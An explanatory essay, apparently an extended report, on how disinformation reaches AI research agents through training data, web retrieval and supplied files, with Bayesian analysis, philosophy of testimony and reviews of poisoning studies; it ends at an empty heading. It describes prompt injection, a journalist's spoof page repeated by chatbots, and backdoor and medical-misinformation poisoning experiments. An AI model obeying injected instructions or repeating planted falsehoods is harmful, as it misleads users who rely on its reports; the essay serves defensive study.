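# How disinformation threatens AI systems that produce knowledge

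## How AI systems get their information

AI systems that answer questions, write research reports and advise on decisions work mainly from text and data that others produced, and they rarely observe the things they describe. False statements in that material can therefore end up in their answers. *Disinformation* is false or misleading information that someone spreads in order to deceive; *misinformation* is the same thing without the intent. The difference matters for finding out who is responsible, but it may not be visible in the text. For example, a decimal point misplaced by accident produces the same wrong number as one moved on purpose.

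At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). News is still a small part of that use. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people now use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. (The University of Oxford gives the sample as almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.) Two other findings from the survey are more relevant to disinformation. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so they rely on the chatbot to check the news as well as provide it. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about clicking through to original articles, 9% of people used chatbots for news but only 4% said they always or often clicked through, which is fewer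 than half of those users. These figures are self-reported and could be too high or too low.

Using AI to gather information is more common among scientists. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in March 2026, and nearly half reported frequently using AI to gather information and edit, according to its press release *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026).

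### One question, from start to finish

Suppose an official in a city's transport department wants to know whether LED street lighting reduces road accidents at night. She asks a *research agent*, an AI system that plans an inquiry, searches repeatedly, reads or analyses what it finds and writes a report. *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's documentation for one such product, describes the cycle as plan, search, read, iterate, output. The official also attaches a study that a consultant wrote for the city two years ago.

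The agent uses outside information even before its first search. It is built around a *language model*, a system that developers train to predict and produce text using a large body of text called *training data*. The model draws on patterns in this data when it drafts a plan for the official, such as which cities to compare or whether to check if drivers speed up on brighter roads. If nearly all the training data treats brighter streets as safer, the plan may not include a search for evidence of the opposite. Google's product lets the user edit the plan before the run starts, so a user who notices the missing search can add it.

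The consultant's study enters together with the question. Whatever accident figure it contains is in front of the model before any independent source is.

Then the agent searches. Google estimates about 80 search queries for a typical task and up to 160 for the more thorough version of the agent. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes. *Retrieval* means fetching documents or data at the time of a question and giving them to the model to read. The agent might retrieve journal papers, council press releases, a lamp manufacturer's brochure and perhaps a forum thread. It uses what it reads to choose its next query. For example, if a press release credits new lamps with a fall in accidents in one city, the agent searches for more about that city.

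Some agents can also calculate. Schmid's *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* lists code execution among the tools of Google's agent. With such a tool, an agent could calculate the change from a table of accident records, but it cannot go out and measure light levels at night. After its last search, it writes a report with citations for the official to read.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, write this process down formally, and the notation helps to show where a falsehood can sit. At step *t* the agent holds a research state s(t−1), which contains the current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. From that state it selects an action:

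a(t) = π(s(t−1))

The action is one of five: plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. It yields an output o(t), which the agent folds into a new state:

s(t) = U(s(t−1), a(t), o(t))

After the final step *T*, the agent generates the report from the state it has reached, r = G(s(T)).

The output o(t) is evidence from outside when the action is a search or a reading, but when the action is planning, analysis or synthesis, the agent makes o(t) from what it already had. So a false sentence that comes in at step 12 becomes part of the state that selects step 13, and by the time the agent writes the report, it may be working from its own note about the page rather than the page itself. The official's question and attachment are in the initial state, s(0). Training data shaped π, U and G, the rules by which the agent chooses actions, takes notes and writes, but it does not appear among the states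 and outputs, so nobody can identify the step at which a falsehood from training came in.

### Who can write to each source, and how soon it takes effect

Almost anyone can add to the data used to train AI systems, but only slowly. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers gather this data from across the internet, then clean it, filter it and remove duplicates. No one could read it all. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that the pages can change between the day someone compiles the list and the day a developer downloads the content. In later stages of training, developers often collect example answers and ratings from large numbers of people,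 who also add to the training data.

A false claim published today can enter the training data for future models, but it does not change models already in use. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, takes weeks or months, and developers must collect data before it and do more training and testing after it. Once a model has learned a false claim, the claim can remain until the developer retrains or corrects the model, and users have no link they can follow to check it. Systems that keep learning from their users can absorb false claims without this delay. NIST recounts that Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and had to take it down after less than 24 hours of contact with the public.

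Web retrieval is much faster. Anyone who can publish a page that a search engine will list can supply information to AI systems, sometimes within hours. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool ... He Succeeded* (2026) retells the journalist Thomas Germain's BBC account of posting a spoof article on his own website about his skill at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, ChatGPT and two Google products were repeating the story, though Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not, according to the Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Some of the answers added that it might be a joke. This single stunt, on a subject about which there was presumably little else to find, illustrates how fast a falsehood can spread but not how often such attempts work. A retrieved falsehood can also disappear quickly, since an agent that searches after the page has left the index will not find it, but it will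 remain in reports that people have already saved.

Few people are in a position to write the documents that a user supplies, but what they write takes effect immediately. The official chose the consultant's study, but she didn't write it and may never have checked it. In a company, more people can contribute. Google Cloud, in *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, offers the agent to support decisions using private company data as well as the public web, so anyone who can save a file in a connected folder can add to what the model reads. Google advises making sure that uploaded files come from trusted sources. Developers can also shut off web access and limit the agent to their own data, as The Decoder reports in *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents*. This closes the route open to the most strangers, but it also means that if the consultant got the accident figures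 wrong, the agent won't find a web page that contradicts them.

A downloaded dataset depends on the people who collected and cleaned its records, although its numbers make it look more reliable than a web page. Many public repositories accept uploads from any registered user, so almost as many people can publish a dataset there as can publish on the open web. A false dataset takes effect the next time an agent downloads it, and it is harder to spot than a false sentence. The report shows only an average or a percentage that the agent computed from the altered rows, and the official could redo the arithmetic and find no mistake. Agents probably use downloaded datasets less than web search for now, at least in some fields. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which more than 80%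 had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which are systems that write and run programs.

The remaining source is direct measurement and experiment. Publishing a false claim on a website does not change a light meter's readings. Falsifying them requires building, calibrating or controlling the instrument, or running the software that passes its readings on, but a false reading takes effect as soon as it arrives. *The Epistemic Limits of Artificial General Intelligence* (Georgiev and Ivanov, April 2026) cites a 2023 system that connected a language model to automated laboratory equipment and designed and performed complex experimental tasks. The official's research agent has no such equipment. Even a model that does have it receives each reading as a string of digits, and digits from a faulty sensor look like any others.

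All this leaves the agent in a state that philosophers call *epistemic dependence*, which means relying for one's beliefs on information that one has not checked by observation, experiment or proof. An agent can check some things entirely by itself, for example by redoing a calculation or proving a theorem. But it can't prove that a certain street had eleven accidents in 2023, so it has to rely on someone else's report, just as the official does.

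### Planted falsehoods, invented ones and hidden instructions

*Poisoning* means planting false material where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it. NIST uses "data poisoning" only for tampering with training data, whereas Zhu and colleagues also apply the word to tampering with the documents a model searches when it answers. The wider sense is more useful for tracking a falsehood between training data and retrieved documents. Not every bad source involves poisoning, since some errors are accidental.

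A false answer doesn't always come from a bad source. Suppose an agent's report falsely states that LED lamps cut night-time accidents by 30% in a Dutch city. The agent may have found that figure on a web page, or the model may have made it up, which researchers call *hallucination*. Checking the citation usually shows where the error came from. If the cited paper doesn't exist, the model invented it. If the paper exists and contains the false figure, the source is at fault. If the paper gives a different figure, the agent misreported a sound source. This check doesn't work for falsehoods the model learned in training, because they come without a citation, so an outside observer will find it very hard to tell them from hallucinations.

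References invented by AI can also become sources for AI systems. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity in the age of language models, included a survey in which 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question said they used AI tools for research. Most of those users had the tools polish their text, which the study treats as one of several ways AI-generated citations can enter manuscripts. Once a paper with a made-up reference is published, AI agents that retrieve the paper can encounter that reference as they would any other bad source.

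*Prompt injection* is a different problem, although it can reach a system in some of the same ways. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream of text. NIST traces many security weaknesses to this lack of separate channels, because it lets an attacker place commands inside a document that the model was only supposed to read. When the commands are in a web page or file that the system fetches, NIST calls the attack indirect prompt injection. A false accident figure on a web page gives the agent wrong evidence, whereas hidden text ordering the agent to disregard all other studies is an attempt to take control of it. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attempts from their experiments. They leave the agent's model, instructions and tools unchanged and alter only what it can read.

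Prompt injection and disinformation need separate treatment because disinformation would remain a problem even if prompt injection were solved. If engineers found a perfect way to separate instructions from data, the page with the false accident figure would still get through, correctly labelled as data. Prompt injection also belongs to computer security, which has its own literature on it.

### The dependence thesis

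Georgiev and Ivanov argue that greater capability does not remove this dependence. The question is most acute for *general AI*, meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Whether any present system qualifies is disputed, and Georgiev and Ivanov use general AI as a reference point for examining today's systems. Bengio and colleagues use a similar but broader term, "general-purpose AI", which covers existing systems that can perform a variety of tasks.

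The paper argues that AI is not an autonomous judge of truth, because its power depends on existing data, models and outside verification procedures. Access to a vast amount of information is not the same as access to truth. On this view, without sustained links to observation, experiment and institutions that validate results, even the most capable AI depends on knowledge whose truth it has not itself established. The paper makes this claim most firmly about today's advanced systems and extends it by analogy to their likely near-term successors. It acknowledges that the argument does not definitively refute the possibility of a more powerful machine intelligence.

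## Can greater intelligence make up for unreliable information?

Georgiev and Ivanov argue from four premises. First, information counts as knowledge only once someone has tested it, put it in context and interpreted it. Second, AI systems work mainly on information, some of which is unreliable. Third, when competing hypotheses each fit part of the existing data, only new facts and measurements can decide between them. Fourth, a system that deals with the world mainly through symbols, rather than through senses and movement, would not produce such facts in isolation. They conclude that general AI, so far as it works on existing digital knowledge, can speed up research but cannot settle which hypothesis is right.

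The words "in isolation" limit Georgiev and Ivanov's conclusion to systems that only read and calculate, like the city official's research agent. They reject the stronger claim that AI cannot contribute to discovery, and they cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures very accurately. In their view, an AI system can get beyond existing knowledge if people connect it to instruments. For isolated systems, they expect disinformation to be a growing problem. If plausible falsehoods fill the public sphere while reliable data becomes harder to get, a system's power will depend more and more on its filters and on outside checks.

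They also consider the counterargument that future agents might escape these limits by improving themselves, coordinating with one another and connecting more closely to the physical world. Self-improvement and coordination would help much less than a closer connection to the physical world. An agent that rewrites its own code to reason better still has the same accident records. A hundred agents discussing those records may notice more in them, but they don't gain any new ones. A light meter or a traffic camera would provide new evidence.

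Georgiev and Ivanov reply that there is no evidence that an AI system with this kind of independence exists yet, and that human control and institutions remain indispensable to the systems now emerging. They acknowledge that this leaves open the question of what a future system could do. More helpfully, they grant that a system's ceiling depends partly on how closely it is coupled to physical reality. Dependence is then a matter of degree, and it shrinks as the system becomes able to measure more for itself.

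### Ambiguous data and falsified data

Georgiev and Ivanov illustrate the third premise with quantum mechanics. The theory predicts measurements extremely well, yet a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* found physicists sharply divided over what it implies about reality. An AI system could organise the arguments and find gaps in them, but Georgiev and Ivanov argue that it could not tell which interpretation is correct without new empirical evidence.

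This is a reasonable example of data that can't settle which theory is right, but it doesn't involve disinformation. The quantum measurements are accurate and fit several interpretations, so more of the same kind wouldn't help physicists choose between them. Suppose instead that a lamp manufacturer deletes half the night-time accidents from a city's public dataset. One accurate copy of the original police reports would be enough to show the official whether accidents fell, but the agent doesn't have one.

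Georgiev and Ivanov's claims about quantum mechanics do not settle whether a sufficiently intelligent machine could recognize false data. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer to that question.

### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

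The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the official thinks new lamps are as likely as not to have reduced accidents in a town, so her odds are 1 to 1. A trade newsletter then reports that they did. She knows from experience that it would print such a report 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her odds become 9 to 1, and she should be 90% confident that the lamps reduced accidents.

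Now suppose a manufacturer has been feeding the newsletter invented success stories, so that the newsletter would print the report 60% of the time even if the claim were false. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and her confidence should be only 60%. The article may be word for word the same, but it is now more likely to appear when the claim is false, and she can't see that by reading it.

The manufacturer has harmed readers in two ways. It has made the newsletter less informative, which lowers the confidence a reader can justify from 90% to 60%. It has also misled readers who don't know about the invented stories and are still 90% confident. A more intelligent reader might work out that the newsletter has become unreliable and lower her confidence to 60%. She can't get back to 90% by thinking harder about the newsletter, because it no longer contains the information she would need.

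If the newsletter would print the story 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless. The same reasoning applies to everything a system can read. Let R be the whole available record and H the claim. If every possible record is as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, then

P(R | H) = P(R | not H)

and the odds after reading R are the same as the odds before. No method of reasoning gets around this. A system's verdict depends on R and perhaps on some random choices of its own, so if R is equally probable in both cases, each verdict is too. Say the system answers "true" with probability q. It is right with probability q if the claim is true and 1 − q if the claim is false. Starting from even odds, its chance of being right is

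½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

which is no better than tossing a coin.

This condition is very hard to meet, though, because R includes hospital admissions, insurance claims, photographs of the street and anything else the system could consult. A deceiver would have to make all of it look as it would if the lamps worked. For most claims, then, a lot depends on what the deceiver missed and whether the system can find it.

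### Ten copies of one report

Suppose ten websites carry the newsletter's story. An agent that treats them as independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.5, multiplies the ratios to get 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which makes it about 98% confident. Ten reports of this poor quality would justify that confidence if they were independent, and six would be enough to pass 90%. But if all ten websites simply copied the newsletter, the right figure is still 60%. In that case, the agent's multiplication is correct, but it is wrong about where the articles came from.

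The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second opinion adds anything. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers two sources, X and Y, that both assert H. Their combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)

If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both of these probabilities are 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru whose slavish followers add no evidence by agreeing, even if there are a thousand of them. A website that repeats 40% of the newsletter's stories, regardless of whether they are true, also adds nothing, because its ratio is 0.4/0.4, or 1. But if a website phones the town first, and as a result repeats 80% of the true stories and 40% of the false ones, its ratio is 2. When it repeats a story, the odds that the story is true rise from 1.5 to 3, and the official's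 confidence rises from 60% to 75%.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. A copied report can sometimes count as extra evidence. For example, if a news site does no reporting but has chosen the few agencies it copies for their accuracy, its decision to copy an agency is some evidence that the agency is reliable. The ten websites add no such evidence unless they picked the newsletter for its accuracy, but an agent still shouldn't automatically discard every repeated report. Any method that takes a vote across sources first has to determine how much repeated reports should count.

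### What a more intelligent reader can do

A capable agent can often detect copying by comparing the dates, wording and mistakes of the ten articles. If all ten misspell the same street name, they probably have a common origin, and the agent should count them as one report and lower its confidence from 98% to 60%. Deceivers can also use intelligence to remove such signs.

A more intelligent system can also consider a source's motives. Goldman cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knows the sponsor can make better use of the result. One would expect a company's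 study to favour the drug almost regardless of the drug's merits, so an unfavourable conclusion is surprising and probably stronger evidence.

Another method is to work out what else would have to be true if the claim were true. If new lamps cut night-time accidents by 30%, hospital admissions from night-time crashes should have fallen, and daytime accidents should have stayed about the same. Suppose the hospital has no connection with the newsletter, and a fall in its admissions is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Finding such a fall raises the odds from 1.5 to 6, or 86% confidence. The agent needed intelligence to see that the admissions mattered, but the gain in confidence depends on hospital staff having recorded them truthfully.

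Sometimes no existing record is good enough and the agent has to choose an experiment. Suppose the town lowered its speed limit the same month it changed the lamps. Counting accidents on the same streets again wouldn't help the agent tell the two explanations apart, because both predict a fall. A good agent would look for streets that got new lamps and kept the old limit. It might also propose that the town install its next batch of lamps on a randomly chosen half of the remaining streets. A better reasoner would need fewer experiments, perhaps only one, but the town would still have to put up the lamps and count the accidents.

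One would expect more capable models to be better at all of this, but whether they are is a matter for experiments.

### Proof, experiment and the past

How far a system can get without trusting anyone depends on the field.

Mathematics is the most favourable case. Mathematicians can write a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and the software then checks every step against fixed rules. It accepts the proof only if each step follows, even if the proof was written by a liar or a language model that makes things up, so disinformation has very little effect on the check.

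However, the check covers only the steps from the definitions and assumptions to the stated theorem. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem means what its author intended, since a mistake in a definition can produce a valid proof of a different theorem. The checking software also has to be sound. And a proof can't establish what happened on a street. A statistician might formally prove that a formula gives an unbiased estimate of the lamps' effect, provided that the accident records are complete. The software can confirm that the proof is valid, but it can't detect whether any accidents are missing from the records.

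Laboratory scientists can repeat an experiment, and a false report doesn't change how chemicals react. Georgiev and Ivanov say that the natural sciences have clearer procedures for validating claims than the social sciences and humanities, though they call this a difference of degree. But Hardwig (1985) observed in *Epistemic Dependence* that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. Most results therefore rest on trust, even when they could be checked.

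A failed replication can also be ambiguous. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who wrote that a layman whose laboratory result contradicts established science could rightly assume he had made a mistake. An AI system that has just started running a laboratory is in much the same position. It needs a record of reproducing known results before its disagreement with the literature is strong evidence that the literature is wrong.

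Historians can look for more documents or independent witnesses, but they can't observe the past again the way a chemist can repeat a measurement. If the only surviving account of a siege is by a court chronicler who would have claimed victory whatever happened, nobody can work out from it who won.

Claims about current events can be just as hard to check at first, but many get easier with time. Goldman gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can assess the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. People without expertise can therefore judge experts by how their earlier predictions turned out.

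The forecasting platform Metaculus settles each question against objective criteria. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, gives the platform's historical Brier scores as 0.107 to 0.126. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

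Track records are less reliable when someone is trying to deceive, because a source can be accurate for years about things that are easy to check and then lie about something that isn't. Waiting for the answer may also be impossible, since the official might have to sign the lighting contract first.

### Human experts depend on testimony too

People also get most of their beliefs from others, any of whom could be lying or mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the term "Vulnerability Problem" for the question of why a hearer should still believe a speaker.

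Hardwig describes this kind of reliance as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B might be a patient, A a cancer researcher and p the claim that a certain drug doesn't work. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has done the necessary research, and they add nothing to the evidence against the drug. Hardwig adds that a sound chain of people relying on one another in this way has to end with someone who has the evidence. A planted falsehood can do so much damage because everyone else in the chain may have behaved reasonably even though the person at the end made the claim up.

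Scientists depend on each other in this way even within their own field. Hardwig's main example is a 99-author physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent about as long building and improving the equipment. Five groups in different regions then analysed more than two million pictures. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any single member.

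He also thinks trying to escape this dependence would make things worse, because someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

Goldman replies that a layperson's trust need not be as blind as Hardwig makes it look. A novice who can't follow an expert's reasons can still compare how well two experts answer each other's objections, find out whether other experts agree, look at credentials and interests, and check past predictions. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide to expertise, and this warning applies to language models because they write fluently about almost anything. Hardwig also allows a layperson to reject an expert who is lying or biased, so the two philosophers disagree less than it first appears. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) takes up Hardwig's cases and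 proposes how belief on trust can count as knowledge.

All this weakens one reading of Georgiev and Ivanov, that AI systems can't judge what is true because they rely on unchecked testimony. Everyone who wrote the particle physics paper relied on it too, so that reliance alone can't be what separates AI systems from human experts.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the comparison. It argues that language models cannot deserve trust because nothing inside them can test, withdraw or defend a claim, and that greater fluency makes them more dangerous. This argument is more convincing for a model that only writes text than for an agent with tools, which can run a calculation or submit a proof to a checker and drop whatever fails. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids the dispute by attributing no beliefs or intentions to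 the models. It notes that users may treat fluent output as something like testimony, and examines what conditions must hold for professionals to rely on it.

### What is different about AI systems

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's idea to AI. They expect people to rely increasingly on AI agents that rely on other agents, and they warn that critical review by humans could become obsolete. The physicists in Hardwig's example met to argue about how to analyse their data before they published. A research agent finishes its report in minutes and may pass it to another agent before any person has read it. This speed does harm when agents produce conclusions faster than anyone checks them, but it can also help, because an agent has time to open every reference in a report, which few human readers do.

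The larger difference may be that so many people use the same model. When a newspaper fools one official, one city makes a mistake. If officials in fifty cities put the same question to the same model and the same false page turns up each time, they may get fifty reports that agree. These would look like fifty opinions, but by Goldman's reasoning they might be worth little more than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* summarises the theoretical version of this worry, from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021): when institutions share one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them, and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears.

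Using several different models should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of results, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

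Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade the others. It gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Shared mistakes like these make a second model a weaker check on the first. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes independence that comes from deciding autonomously from independence that comes from having different perspectives, and considers both valuable. Two models that never communicate decide autonomously, but they may not have different perspectives if they learned from much the same text.

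How alarming these figures are depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the choice of baseline, models and questions. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are tempting, and people who don't know the right answer would tend to pick them too. Kim and colleagues also used exam questions with no planted falsehoods, so their results show that models share mistakes, but not that the same disinformation would fool them all.

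Sharing a model also has an advantage. A developer who finds a widely used model repeating a false claim can in principle correct it for every user at once, whereas someone has to correct a rumour person by person. Until the developer does so, the model can repeat the claim to all of its users.

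## False information in training data

A language model learns false claims the same way it learns true ones, because nothing in pre-training checks whether the text is true. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable after the same text.

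Suppose many web articles in a chatbot's training data repeat a lamp manufacturer's false claim that LED street lighting cuts night-time accidents by 30%. Each repetition makes "30%" slightly more probable after words like "LED lighting cuts night-time accidents by". When the city official later asks the chatbot about street lighting, it writes its answer one token at a time, favouring tokens that are probable given her question and the answer so far, so it may well repeat the 30% figure.

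Other articles may give a different figure. Say a fraction f of the passages that start this way continue with "30%" and the rest continue with "5%". If the model gives "30%" a probability of q, its average loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f/q = (1 − f)/(1 − q), so the loss is smallest when q = f. In this simplified case, the model gives each figure a probability equal to its share of the text. Nine false passages out of ten would give the false figure a probability of 90%, but nine out of 9,000 would give it 0.1%.

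Real models also use context, so one might learn to continue a brochure with "30%" and a journal article with "5%". *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that when claims in the training data conflict, which one a model learns depends on how often each appears or how trustworthy its source looks.

There is some evidence that, in practice, the proportion of documents supporting a false claim matters more than their number. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of how language models learn clinical information, examined models whose training data is public. Their tendency to make unsupported medical claims tracked the proportion of documents supporting those claims more closely than the number. Across the general-purpose models in the study, 85% of answers denied the false claims and 10% supported them. The wording of the question also mattered.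 All the models denied that there is any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, but two gave technical-sounding false explanations when asked *how* vaccines contain microchips.

### What filtering and later training remove

Before training, developers extract the main text from each web page and discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding text to web pages that accept public contributions, then ran those pages through an openly released set of filters. They estimated that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page would have about a 0.13% chance of getting it into the training data.

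The filters removed about 94% of the altered pages that reached them, but also about 93% of the same kind of page with its original text. They screen for bad writing, so they don't detect a false accident figure in a well-written paragraph. Removing duplicates made no difference to the planted text either, probably because that filter compares whole documents, and two different pages containing the same claim don't count as duplicates. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, rewriting preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims.

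Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is a larger share than Wikipedia contributes to one large training set (0.067%). The comparison is a little alarming, but an attacker would have to try to alter every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. The researchers did not alter any live websites, and they note that major AI companies may use different crawlers and filters.

After pre-training, developers usually train a model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing text, a step called *instruction tuning*. This step may weaken what the model learned from planted text. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included passages praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted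 company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, planted passages making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning on unrelated material, the effect shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Tuning removed less of the effect in the smallest model, where it shrank from about 19 points to 7.

That is encouraging, but a preference between two aircraft makers may be easier to reverse than a factual claim, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by commercial standards.

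### What 250 documents did

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners showed that 250 documents could poison models of very different sizes (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The study didn't test whether 250 false articles can make a model assert a falsehood.

The researchers planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string of characters, called the trigger. In the planted documents, gibberish followed the trigger. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and normal text otherwise. The documents contained no false claims about the world.

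The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

- planted text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- all training text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- planted share: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

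For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as large, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both models. The researchers measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the perplexity of the poisoned models' text rose by more than 200. With only 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not work.

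Here the number of planted documents mattered and their share of the training data did not, which seems to conflict with the calculation about street lighting. One likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the planted documents, so gibberish follows it every time, however much other text the model trains on. The claim about LED lamps, however, is mixed in with everything else that people have written about them. A false claim about a subject that almost nobody has covered would be more like the trigger, although Souly and colleagues did not test one.

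The researchers also tried other backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German, which further training on clean text gradually weakened. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the realistic safety training that developers give a model before release, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came much closer to testing disinformation. They put false medical statements into copies of The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, and trained models on those copies. According to TechSpot, the statements covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with misinformation, then lowered the amount to see when the harm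 would stop.

At the lowest level, misinformation about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The article's headline continues "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised", which is a strong conclusion to draw from a rise of that size. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that if the misinformation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result is worth taking seriously, but it needs repeating, preferably on a second dataset.

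TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level. Without a clean model's error rate for comparison, that figure doesn't show how much harm the misinformation did. Models trained on larger amounts of misinformation also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers hadn't targeted.

The paper's abstract describes a simulated attack on The Pile, but some accounts could give the impression that the team tampered with commercial products. NYU Langone, the hospital where the lead researcher works, describes misinformation going into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2".

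The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing between models by those scores would have had no warning. A benchmark contains a fixed set of questions and can miss a false claim that none of them covers. TechSpot reports that neither rewording the prompts nor instruction tuning repaired the damage. Graf and colleagues found something different for brand preferences, but the two teams planted different material and measured different things, so it is hard to say which result to expect from another model.

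Alber and colleagues then tried to catch the harmful answers as the models produced them. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer and looks up the relationship between them in a *knowledge graph*, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, so about 8% got through. The abstract also gives an F1 score, which combines the hit rate R with the precision P, the proportion of flagged passages that really were harmful:

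F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 0.857 and a recall of 0.919 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. A hospital might accept that, since a person can review the flags.

The larger limitation is that the program can only check an answer against what is in the graph. A treatment approved last month may not be there yet, and the people who build the graph also depend on published literature, some of which is out of date. Such databases exist for medicine, but the official is unlikely to find one for street lighting.

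### From false answers to wrong decisions

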